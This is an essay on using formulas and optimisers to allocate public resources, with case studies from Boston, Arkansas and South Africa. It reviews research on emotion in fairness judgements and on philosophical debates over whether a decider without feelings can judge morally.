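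Transplant centres could still choose recipients for some livers themselves rather than follow the score, including many livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. This gave young patients another route to a transplant. It also returned part of the decision to individual doctors, whose choices the national scheme had partly replaced.

### Boston's school timetable

Boston was spending more than $100 million a year on school transport when it asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for help in 2017. A district can use fewer buses if its schools start at different times. Three schools that each need ten buses need 30 in total if they all start at 8:30, but the same ten buses might serve all three if they start an hour apart. The saving depends on which schools start when, because a bus has to finish one route in time to begin another nearby.

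*Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a program that first generated several possible sets of routes for each school, some using fewer buses and others giving shorter rides. The program then chose one set for each school so that the whole district needed as few buses as possible. Boston used the new routes in 2017, ran 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year.

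The researchers then let the start times vary as well. Besides saving money, the district wanted high schools to start later, because medical research had linked early starts to lost sleep among teenagers. It also wanted to get young children home before dark and share the convenient times more fairly between neighbourhoods. The researchers used the optimiser to weigh these aims against the cost of buses, and district officials could compare the timetables that resulted from giving each aim more or less importance.

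By the district's figures, the plan it chose would have raised the share of older students starting at 8:00 or later from 27% to 94% and cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The School Committee unanimously approved the reform in December 2017.

But about 85% of schools would have had to change their hours. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon, so working parents would have needed hours of extra childcare. Parents protested at meetings and online, and the superintendent withdrew the timetable before the end of the month. The district kept the savings from the new bus routes, which had not required families to change their schedules.

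In a 2018 *Wired* article, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, defended the attempt, arguing that the old timetable had favoured wealthier and whiter parts of the city and that many of the loudest protesters came from families who stood to lose that advantage. If he was right, those protesters were defending an unfair distribution. But some objections did not depend on privilege. A parent who had arranged a fixed work shift around an 8:30 start would bear a loss that a family choosing a school for the first time would not. Citywide averages do not show such losses, and the parents facing them had little chance to contest their own school's time before the district announced it.

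### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to decide how many hours of care they needed. The state then replaced that judgement with a formula, which applied a fixed rule and did not optimise anything. Nurses still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but a computer used about 60 of the answers to put each person in a category, and each category had a set number of hours.

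*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018), published in *The Verge*, describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32 after the change. This was a cut of 43%, although her condition had not improved. Other people gained hours. A one-point difference in a nurse's score for one of a handful of answers could move someone to another category and change their care by dozens of hours a month.

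The categories missed facts that any visitor would have noticed. Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who represented people who had lost hours, described a man recorded as having no foot problems because he had no foot. The contractor had also installed a version of the software that did not properly account for diabetes, and an error in the coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

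State officials replied that the old method had been unfair too. Two people with the same needs could receive different hours because different nurses had visited them, and a nurse might favour someone she liked. The officials said a formula would treat like cases alike. This was a serious argument, but it held only if the formula correctly classified which cases were alike, and it failed to do this for people with cerebral palsy.

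The people who sued won on a different point, that the department had announced new rules for the programme without telling the public that a formula would set people's hours, so nobody had been able to comment on it. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the formula to the plaintiffs. A trial judge struck the formula down in 2018, and at the start of 2019 the state moved to a method that added up the time a person needs for particular tasks, such as bathing and eating.

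### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. To decide who qualifies, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares each applicant's details with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil registration. It also asks the applicant's bank how much money has come into their account that month. If the total exceeds R624, the agency refuses the grant. When the two checks conflict, the agency follows the bank check.

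This too is a fixed rule, which SASSA's computers apply every month to millions of people.

The automated bank check treats every deposit as income, including money a person is holding for someone else, and it makes no allowance for relatives who share an account. The High Court judge Twala (2025) described this fault in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Suppose, for example, that Thandi has no job and no savings, and her brother pays R700 into her account so that she can buy school uniforms for his children. The computer refuses her the grant because the deposit is above the R624 limit, although her income is zero.

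The databases also caused errors because people stayed on the lists for student aid or unemployment insurance after they had stopped receiving anything. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate by a South African research unit that using records one to two years out of date would wrongly reject about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The unit inferred this from the age of the data and how often people change jobs, and had not checked individual decisions.

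The government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify. In March 2023, 14 million applied and 8.3 million succeeded. Automation does not explain the whole gap. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links the new online process to a fall in the number of recipients in 2022, when approvals dropped from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. But the regulations that moved applications wholly online also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which alone would have excluded many people. The government raised the limit to R624 later in 2022 to settle an earlier lawsuit.

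People the system had wrongly refused had little chance to correct the mistake. Appeals were also online, and the regulations barred any evidence not included in the original application. The application form had no place to upload such evidence. Thandi could appeal but could not send the tribunal a message from her brother about the uniforms.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in 2023, arguing that the process arbitrarily denied people a right to social assistance that South Africa's constitution guarantees within the state's available resources. The National Treasury replied that any system that pays out public money needs safeguards against fraud, and that no other method proved a person's income as reliably as a bank check. It also argued that a broader appeal process could correct individual mistakes. The Treasury said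 the cost could rise by up to R60 billion a year if the state ignored gifts, loans and other irregular payments.

In January 2025, Twala agreed that the state needed safeguards but ruled that the ones it used were unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the state had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. SASSA had also called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala ruled that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments to which the person has a legal right. Thandi's R700 meets neither definition. He ordered the state to accept applications at SASSA's offices, to allow new evidence on appeal, and to plan increases in the grant and the income limit.

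Twala rejected one of the complaints, which was about the online form asking applicants how they get by and how much they received last month, including gifts. The campaigners wanted those questions removed, but he found them legitimate, since an official can ask about a gift without counting it as income. He objected to the automatic checks using one figure regardless of what it meant, not to the state collecting information about people's lives.

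The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, SASSA's lawyer told the court that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automated decisions with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury's lawyer said the campaigners' demands would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful* gives the grant's total cost in March 2025 as R35.2 billion. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, replied that they were asking for small increases closer to inflation, and pointed out that the order required SASSA only to offer new applicants another way to apply, not to give up its online system.

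Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the judges had not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The government's proposal for a permanent basic income policy is on hold until the judges rule.

### Which systems failed by their own standard

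Twala quoted a test that South African courts use when someone challenges a government decision as irrational. A judge asks whether the means the government chose are rationally related to its purpose, even if better means were available. This lenient version of instrumental rationality separates two complaints that people often make together: that a system did not achieve its aim, and that it did but the result was still wrong.

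| System | Main fault | Did it fail by its own standard? |
|---|---|---|
| US care management | Wrong target | Yes, if the aim was to find the sickest patients |
| UK liver score | Unwelcome distribution | Not over five years, apart from the error about cancer; yes over a lifetime |
| Boston timetable | Unwelcome distribution, with too little hearing | No |
| Arkansas home care | Missing circumstances and missing hearing | Yes, where it misjudged people's needs |
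| South African grant | Missing circumstances and missing hearing | Yes, if the aim was to reach everyone without means; no, if it was to limit spending |

The care-management program is the clearest failure of instrumental rationality. Hospitals wanted to find patients with great needs, but the program predicted cost and so overlooked many of them. Even an administrator with no interest in racial justice would have had a reason to change the target. The repair supports this diagnosis, since changing what the program predicted removed 84% of the measured bias. It would not have done so if the fault had been optimisation itself or a computer's inability to sympathise with patients.

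Boston's school timetable is the clearest real conflict between an optimiser's result and people's moral judgement. The optimiser found a timetable that served the district's stated aims, but people disagreed about whether better sleep for teenagers and a fairer timetable across neighbourhoods justified disrupting so many families. A faster computer or better data would not have satisfied a parent whose child finished school in the early afternoon under the new timetable. A designer could have added a penalty for each hour by which a school's day moved, but a large penalty would also have preserved more of the old timetable's unfairness.

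The liver score falls between these two. If the transplant service wanted to save as many years of life as possible, the five-year window measured that poorly, and young patients could object that the score failed at the service's own goal. If it wanted to prevent deaths in the next few years, the score worked, and their complaint was about fairness. A longer window would not end the disagreement, because older patients could then object that the score counted their lives for less.

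In Arkansas and South Africa, the rules left out facts relevant to their own purpose. The Arkansas rules didn't account for a man without a foot needing more help to walk, and the South African rules didn't account for the fact that R700 for someone else's children does not feed Thandi. Neither mistake raises a hard moral question. Fixed rules are prone to such mistakes because the people who write them have to anticipate every relevant fact, while a visiting nurse can respond to one that nobody foresaw. But the nurses in Arkansas may have given similar people different hours, so returning to their discretion could have brought back a different unfairness.

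A hearing helps with these mistakes because the person affected often knows the missing fact, so an agency that cared only about accuracy would want appeals that admit new evidence. The Arkansas Supreme Court, however, upheld the order because the state had not told people about the formula in time for them to comment, which would have been true even if every number of hours had been correct. People are owed an explanation whether or not the decision is mistaken, as Gabriel argued about public institutions generally.

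The verdict on the South African checks also depends heavily on whose account of their aim one accepts. Judged by the law's stated purpose of supporting people who cannot support themselves, the checks worked badly. Twala concluded that the state kept using them to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury denied this and said they were meant to exclude people who did not qualify. If Twala was right, the checks were an effective means to an aim that the state had not openly adopted. Brickhill told the appeal court that a government that can't afford to pay everyone who qualifies should change the criteria openly. A stricter income limit would still leave poor people without the grant, but they would know which rule had excluded them and could challenge it.

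## What emotions contribute to human judgements of fairness

The Boston parents who protested against the new timetable judged it unfair, and many were presumably angry. Their anger may have followed from their judgement, or it may have helped them reach it. A system without feelings could in principle make the same judgement if anger only follows from it, but would need a substitute for anger if anger contributes to it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to distinguish between these possibilities by having people play simple games for money and studying people whose brain injuries changed their emotions.

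### Turning down free money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Each player gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

People rarely play this way. In industrialised societies, the most common offer is about half the sum, and responders reject offers of around 20% about half the time, according to Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* reports that proposers tend to offer between 30% and 50% regardless of the sum's size.

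Responders often say that a low offer made them angry. Sanfey and colleagues looked for signs of this in the brain by putting 19 people in a scanner that tracks blood flow as a measure of brain activity. Each person first met ten supposed partners, then responded to one offer from each of them and to the same ten offers from a computer. Half the offers split $10 evenly, and the rest gave the responder $1, $2 or $3. Everyone accepted the even splits, but they rejected offers of $1 and $2 more often when they thought a person had made them.

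The anterior insula, a brain region that responds to pain, disgust and anger, was more active when people received unfair offers from another person than when they received fair offers or the same unfair offers from a computer. The response was stronger for offers of $1 than $2, and people with a stronger response rejected more offers. Unfair offers also increased activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind, but this increase did not predict whether they would accept an offer. Sanfey and colleagues suggested that an emotional wish to resist unfairness competes with the goal of making money. The correlation between insula activity and rejection was moderate, at most 0.45, and was measured in only 19 people.

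Some responders reject an unfair offer because they want to punish the proposer. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* tested this with the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer still keeps the rest. People rejected unfair offers less often than in the ultimatum game, so the desire to punish partly explains their behaviour. But some people still rejected unfair offers, and the insula was active in both games.

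### What brain damage does to rejection

If emotion makes people reject low offers and calculation makes them accept, people with weaker emotional reactions should accept more. Nitsch, Strenger and colleagues (2021), in *Lesion evidence for a causal role of the insula*, tested 30 stroke patients with damage to the insula and 30 whose strokes had spared it. Each patient responded to 55 offers from a €10 pot, and the researchers paid out one of them at the end. The patients accepted the following shares of offers:

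| Offer to the patient | Insula damaged | Insula spared |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 38% | 21% |
| €2 | 49% | 25% |
| €3 | 59% | 29% |
| €4 | 67% | 48% |
| €5 | 82% | 87% |

Patients with insula damage accepted far more unequal offers than the comparison group, but the groups did not differ reliably on equal offers. This is better evidence than a brain scan provides that the insula influences these decisions. However, the patients with insula damage had larger injuries overall, which Nitsch and colleagues adjusted for, and their damage often reached a neighbouring region. An earlier study found no difference in acceptance, but it included only seven patients with insula damage and could easily have missed a difference.

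Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, has the opposite effect. People with this injury often keep their intelligence but lose much of their compassion, guilt and embarrassment. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe a man, EVR, who had a tumour removed from this area at 35. He still scored average or better on nearly every test of reasoning and language, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced.

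Patients like EVR have rejected unfair offers more often than other people, contrary to the simple view that they should be coolly calculating responders. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had such patients respond to 22 proposers who each offered part of $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. Shamay-Tsoory, Gohary and Hirschberger found the same pattern when they tested eight patients and 18 healthy people on a modified version of the game.

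Koenigs and Tranel attribute this result to the region's role in controlling emotional reactions. Patients may feel less guilt and compassion but lose their temper more easily when provoked. If so, the injury weakens some emotions but leaves anger less restrained, so these patients' choices can't show how a person without emotions would play.

Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, conclude instead that patients with this damage undervalue money they cannot see or will receive later, so they have less reason to tolerate an unfair split. They compared seven such patients with six people whose damage lay outside the frontal lobes and 14 healthy people. When offers appeared only on a screen, the patients again rejected more of the unfair ones. But when the proposer also handed over an envelope containing the cash,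 the patients accepted about as often as everyone else.

Their other measurements are also evidence against uncontrolled anger as the explanation. The patients rated unfair offers as no more infuriating than other people did. Unfair offers raised skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, more than fair offers did in healthy people, but not in the five patients tested. The patients also rejected a computer's unfair offers as often as a person's, although they rated the computer's as less unfair. With so few patients, Moretti and colleagues could have missed a modest difference in anger. Still, the patients recognised unfairness without the usual bodily reaction to it.

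The same injury also changes how people treat others. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* (2009) describes six patients who gave away less money than other people when they could divide it as they liked, and were less trustworthy when a partner relied on them to pay money back. They had normal expectations about what other players would do. The best explanation was that they were less sensitive to guilt.

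More recent studies show that the damage also affects rationality in more than one way. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, found that patients choosing between artworks, chocolate bars or gambles varied more from one choice to the next, but their preferences were not circular. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, found that irrelevant facts, such as the previous bet, biased people with damage in this area less than healthy people in a betting task.

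### Dislike of inequality as a term in a formula

Economists can represent a responder's behaviour without describing the brain at all. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function in which people care about their own share but also dislike inequality. For two people it is:

Utility = own share − e × (amount by which the other person gets more) − g × (amount by which one gets more oneself)

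The number e measures how much a person dislikes being behind, which economists often call envy, and g measures how much they dislike being ahead, or guilt. At most one of the two gaps is above zero in any division.

Suppose Ana is the responder, her e is 0.5, and a proposer offers her €2 out of €10:

- Accept: 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1
- Reject: 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 0) = 0

Ana rejects the €2 because accepting it would score −1 and rejecting it scores zero. She would accept any offer above €2.50. An offer of €3, for example, scores 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1. If she didn't care about inequality, e would be zero and she would accept any positive offer.

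Guilt matters when Ana controls the money herself. If she can divide €10 as she likes, each euro she gives away narrows the gap by €2. She will therefore share equally if g is more than 0.5 and keep everything if it is less. The patients who gave away less money behaved like people with a low g. Nitsch and colleagues fitted the envy part of the formula to their own patients' choices and found that e was lower on average in the group with insula damage.

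The formula shows that a utility function can include a feeling about fairness like any other preference. Rejecting €2 is irrational for someone who only wants money, but it is the best choice for Ana. An optimiser could make the same choice by maximising the same formula, without feeling anger.

But the formula doesn't show whether emotion causes a rejection. Ana might reject €2 because the offer infuriates her, or because she calmly follows a rule against accepting less than a quarter of the money. Her choices and the value of e would be the same either way. The formula also doesn't explain why people reject an offer from a person more often than the same offer from a computer.

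The impunity game creates a more serious problem. If Ana rejects €2 in this game, she gets nothing and the proposer still gets €8, so her utility is 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4, compared with −1 if she accepts. Someone who disliked only inequality would never reject, because rejecting widens the gap. Some people reject anyway, perhaps because they don't want to go along with an insult. A designer could add another term for this, but would first have to notice that people care about it.

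### Taking meals from children

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares a person's own share with other people's, but an official dividing therapy between Ana and Ben receives no share. *The Right and the Good* (Hsu, Anen and Quartz, 2008) studied a choice closer to the official's. In the study, 26 volunteers decided how to take donated meals away from Ugandan orphans while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers had set aside $5 for each group of three children, and the volunteers knew their choices would determine how many meals the children received.

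The University of Illinois News Bureau describes the choice as one between taking all the cuts from a single child and spreading them over more children but losing more meals in total. For example, the first option might take 12 meals from one child and the second eight from each of two, a total loss of four more meals. On a screen, a ball rolled towards a lever that could send it to either option. The volunteers mostly accepted a larger total loss to spread it more evenly, and they found the task painful. One of the researchers told Begley, in *which orphans do you want to starve*, that several came out saying, "This is the worst experiment I've ever been in".

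Activity in the putamen varied with the total number of meals, while activity in the insula varied with inequality. Activity in a third area, which includes part of the caudate nucleus, varied with a measure combining the two. This combined measure resembles the objectives in the therapy example.

The scans don't show that emotion made the volunteers care about equality. The insula also responds to unfair offers, disgust and pain, but it responds to hunger and thirst too, so its activity doesn't identify what a person feels. Even if the volunteers did feel distress, they might have worked out that a division was unequal and then felt bad about it. *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* (Güroğlu, Will and Crone, 2014) found that people who chose an unequal split of money showed insula activity whether the split favoured themselves or the other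 person. That activity could be a response to inequality or to breaking a rule about sharing.

Damage to the insula could help show what emotions contribute to judgements of fairness if it changed how people divide goods between others. But Nitsch and colleagues tested only offers that gave the patient as much as the other player or less, so their result concerns people's resistance to being treated unfairly themselves.

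### Harming one person to save several

Psychologists have more often used dilemmas about killing to study the conflict between total benefit and fairness to individuals. In one, a runaway boxcar will hit five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a bridge into its path. In another, someone can divert the boxcar onto a track where it will hit one person instead. Many people who would divert the boxcar would refuse to push the bystander.

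The psychologist Joshua Greene explained this with a dual-process theory. On this theory, pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction against the act, and people need deliberate reasoning to overcome it and choose the larger number of lives. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* summarises evidence that people with more working memory chose to save the larger number more often, and that a distracting task slowed those choices but not refusals. Self-control seems to matter in the ultimatum game too, since people with more of it accept more unequal splits, according to *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*. These results give some support to the idea that calculation competes with feeling in healthy people.

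In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) presented 50 scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The groups gave similar answers when the scenario raised no moral question or the harm was indirect. They differed when the act was direct and emotionally charged and healthy people disagreed about it, such as smothering one's baby to save a group of people. In these cases, the odds of approving the act were about five times as high for the patients with ventromedial damage as for the other groups. But all six of these patients rejected acts such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

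The patients therefore still knew that some acts were wrong. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on learned rules, including rules against harming people and in favour of saving more lives. When these rules conflicted, the patients lacked the emotional reaction that makes other people hesitate. People who suffer the same damage early in life may never learn the rules properly. Schneider and Koenigs report that these people approve of violent acts that benefit only themselves, which suggests that emotion helps people acquire moral judgement as well as use it.

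*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the reverse pattern after damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Patients with this damage were less willing than other people to harm one person to save several, and showed more arousal while deciding. Together, the findings on the two kinds of damage are evidence that arousal affects such judgements.

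The dilemmas are harder to reconcile with the ultimatum game, where patients with ventromedial damage seem to become less calculating. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results, and notes that players in the game win or lose real money, whereas people answering a dilemma only say what ought to happen. Koenigs and colleagues add that the dilemmas call for concern for other people, while a low offer frustrates the responder personally. Someone could feel too little concern for others and also have too little control over their own frustration.

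Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", but the philosopher Guy Kahane and others doubt that the label fits. Utilitarianism requires equal concern for everyone, and someone might push the bystander only because harming him doesn't trouble them much. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) found that people who made these choices tended to have more self-centred attitudes, identify less with humanity as a whole and be more lenient about clear wrongdoing. They were no more likely to express impartial concern for others. *Cold or calculating?* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) offers some support from brain imaging, linking some of these choices to a weaker aversion to harming people.

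The choices also vary in ways that impartial concern can't explain. *Sidetracked by trolleys* notes that ordinary people are more willing to sacrifice someone when they themselves benefit, and that their answers depend on whether the people at risk are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers.

People who give a kidney to a stranger come much closer to the utilitarian ideal, since they accept surgery for someone else's benefit. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that they show more empathic concern than other people and are better at recognising fear in a face. Weak emotion may make it easier to harm one person to help several, but the evidence from these donors suggests that concern for strangers often depends on strong emotion.

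The criticism weakens the dilemmas as evidence about how people divide goods. Giving Ana 90 hours of therapy and Ben 10 is a different act from pushing someone off a bridge, and a willingness to push reveals little about how someone would divide the hours. The criticism also makes patients with ventromedial damage a poor model for an optimiser that maximises total benefit. The optimiser's formula gives each unit of benefit equal weight, whoever receives it, while the patients keep more for themselves when they have money to share.

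### When sympathy makes a division less fair

The strongest argument against relying on feeling is that people sympathise with some people much more than with others. The psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up some people and leaves the rest in the dark. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he argues that people empathise most readily with those who are close to them, similar to them or attractive, and respond more strongly to one suffering child than to statistics about thousands.

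In an experiment published in 1995 by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants heard an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old waiting for treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. Those children, whom the participants did not know, would then have to wait longer. About a third of the participants asked to listen objectively moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

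People favour an identified person even when they know nothing about them. In a 2003 study, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein gave participants $10 each, then took the money back from some of them at random. Those who kept their money could give part of it to someone who had lost theirs. A draw determined the recipient either before or after the givers decided how much to give. They never learned anything about the recipient, but they gave more when the draw came first. No principle of need, desert or total benefit justifies the difference.

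Group loyalties can similarly distort how people divide resources. *Racial Ingroup Bias and Efficiency Consideration Influence Distributive Decisions* measured electrical brain activity while people chose between equality and total benefit, and found that both favouritism towards their own racial group and concern for total benefit influenced their choices. If people who allocate scarce care rely on such feelings, they may unintentionally disadvantage patients from other groups.

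Taking another person's point of view can also make people fairer. *Perspective taking as a mechanism for children’s developing preferences for equitable distributions* cites an experiment in which children aged three to six became more generous after adults asked them to consider how they or the recipient would react to unequal shares. The participants who moved Sheri up the list had imagined only her feelings. They might have chosen differently if they had also imagined how the children she overtook would feel.

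A doctor who has met Ana but not Ben can partly correct the imbalance by meeting Ben, but nobody can meet everyone on a national waiting list. A formula has an advantage over sympathy because it gives Ben's benefit the same weight whether or not anyone has met him. The care-management program lost much of that advantage by using spending to measure need.

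## Whether a decider without feelings can judge morally

A formula can't feel sorry for Sheri and move her ahead of sicker children. But Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw a machine's lack of feeling as a reason not to let it make some decisions. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should never make such decisions, however intelligent they became.

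### Weizenbaum's objection and McCarthy's reply

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to the book from a US research council, describes deciding as a computation that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take emotions into account and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. Once the clinic has said how many years of life a year of waiting is worth, a computer can decide between Ana and Boris. Setting that value requires a choice, and Weizenbaum thought important choices needed compassion and wisdom that computers would always lack.

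Joseph Weizenbaum attacked the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every problem as a technical one, in terms close to Horkheimer's. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a lecture on his book of the same name, retells one of his examples. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he wanted to keep from computers, partly because nobody can fully understand a large AI program. Someone may know how a chess computer works without knowing why it made a particular move.

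John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's position was hard to determine because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because computers and humans learn from different experiences of the world.

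Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed sharply about computer therapy. Weizenbaum compared it to lobotomy, which "cures" some mental disorders but harms the patient and, he added, the surgeon. He feared that people whose therapist was a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality isn't a cure. In his view, when a program gives wrong answers because someone gave it wrong assumptions, people should criticise the assumptions rather than rationality. He thought work on computer therapy was premature, but asked whether it could be immoral if researchers tested it for effectiveness and side effects, as they test other treatments.

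The care-management program supports McCarthy, since giving it a better target removed most of its bias. But his reply leaves out part of Weizenbaum's objection, that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. If that is wrong in itself, it would still be wrong even if a trial found no side effects.

McCarthy also denied that a computer's different experience must prevent it from understanding people. He pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. But they still feel pain, hunger and fear, so his example doesn't show what a mind without those feelings could understand.

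### The comparison between AI systems and psychopaths

Headlines often call AI systems psychopaths. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) finds two properties that the two share. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion, and both can find effective means to their goals. She means psychopaths who are callous and manipulative but plan carefully and often do well in business, and AI systems that follow the standard design. Both can also recognise feelings they don't share. A con artist can read a victim's mood, and a customer-service chatbot can detect anger and produce a soothing reply.

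AI systems differ from psychopaths in other ways. Psychopaths are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, whereas Nerantzi finds too little evidence that any AI system can feel either. Psychopaths can also reconsider their goals, but an agent built on the standard design only chooses actions that serve the goals it was given.

Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI as calculating their own interest. The comparison fits allocation badly because a program that maximises years of life gains nothing for itself, while a psychopath on a transplant committee might sell places on the list.

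Nerantzi uses the comparison to examine responsibility. Criminal law generally holds psychopaths responsible for their actions because they know the facts and can reason about them. Some philosophers would excuse them, arguing that responding to moral reasons takes emotion as well as intelligence, and that it is unfair to blame someone who can't do it. Others, influenced by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think rationality is enough for blame. On their view, a man who sees nothing wrong with injuring you has in effect judged that your injury doesn't count, and you can blame him for that.

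Most writers on AI deny that machines are responsible, often because machines lack moral emotions. Nerantzi points out that anyone who gives this reason should also reconsider how the law treats psychopaths, and that anyone who holds psychopaths responsible can't excuse a machine just because it feels no guilt. She doesn't choose between these positions, and she accepts that other differences could justify treating machines and psychopaths differently. For example, a machine that can't suffer can't experience prison as a punishment.

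### Whether psychopaths fail at moral judgement

People who call psychopaths amoral usually assume that they feel no guilt and also judge badly. Sackris reviews the evidence for this in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, and some of the most influential comes from the psychologist Robert Blair. In one kind of test, researchers ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Most people think a pupil may speak without raising a hand if the teacher says so, but may not hit another child even with the teacher's permission. Children as young as three can tell the two kinds of rule apart. Blair reported in 1995 that psychopaths were more likely to miss the difference. In a 1997 study, psychopathic men also showed a weaker skin response than other men to pictures of crying faces, though not to threatening pictures such as a coiled snake.

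Sackris considers the evidence for a moral incapacity mixed at best. Researchers have traced the supposed fault to many parts of the brain, and their results conflict. A 2022 analysis of 25 brain-imaging studies reproduced none of the findings of an earlier analysis, although the two shared 16 studies. Sackris suggests that people judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for other questions. If so, no disorder could disable moral judgement and leave other judgement intact.

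If Sackris is right, critics of AI lose their best-known example of an intelligent person who can't judge morally. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they still wouldn't show that a decider with no feelings can judge morally.

### Véliz's argument that algorithms are moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent must be able to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without ever feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble such creatures, because they make decisions that matter morally and feel nothing. Her argument that they aren't moral agents runs roughly as follows:

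1. A moral agent can recognise other people's moral claims and act because of them.
2. To do that, the agent has to understand what it is to harm someone.
3. Nobody can understand this without having some experience of pleasure and pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Algorithms therefore don't understand harm, can't act for moral reasons and aren't moral agents.

Step 3 doesn't require experience of every harm. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what pain is like. But suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says it is hurting her. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks an algorithm's "values" are likewise only items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. On her account, the clinic's formula contains terms for Ana's and Ben's benefit, but their welfare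 doesn't matter to the computer.

Véliz also expects such lists to fail in practice, because rules are at best proxies for moral reasons. A program with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its designer could add an exception for vaccines, but would not foresee every other case. She worries too that people who blame an algorithm for a bad decision will excuse those who designed and commissioned it.

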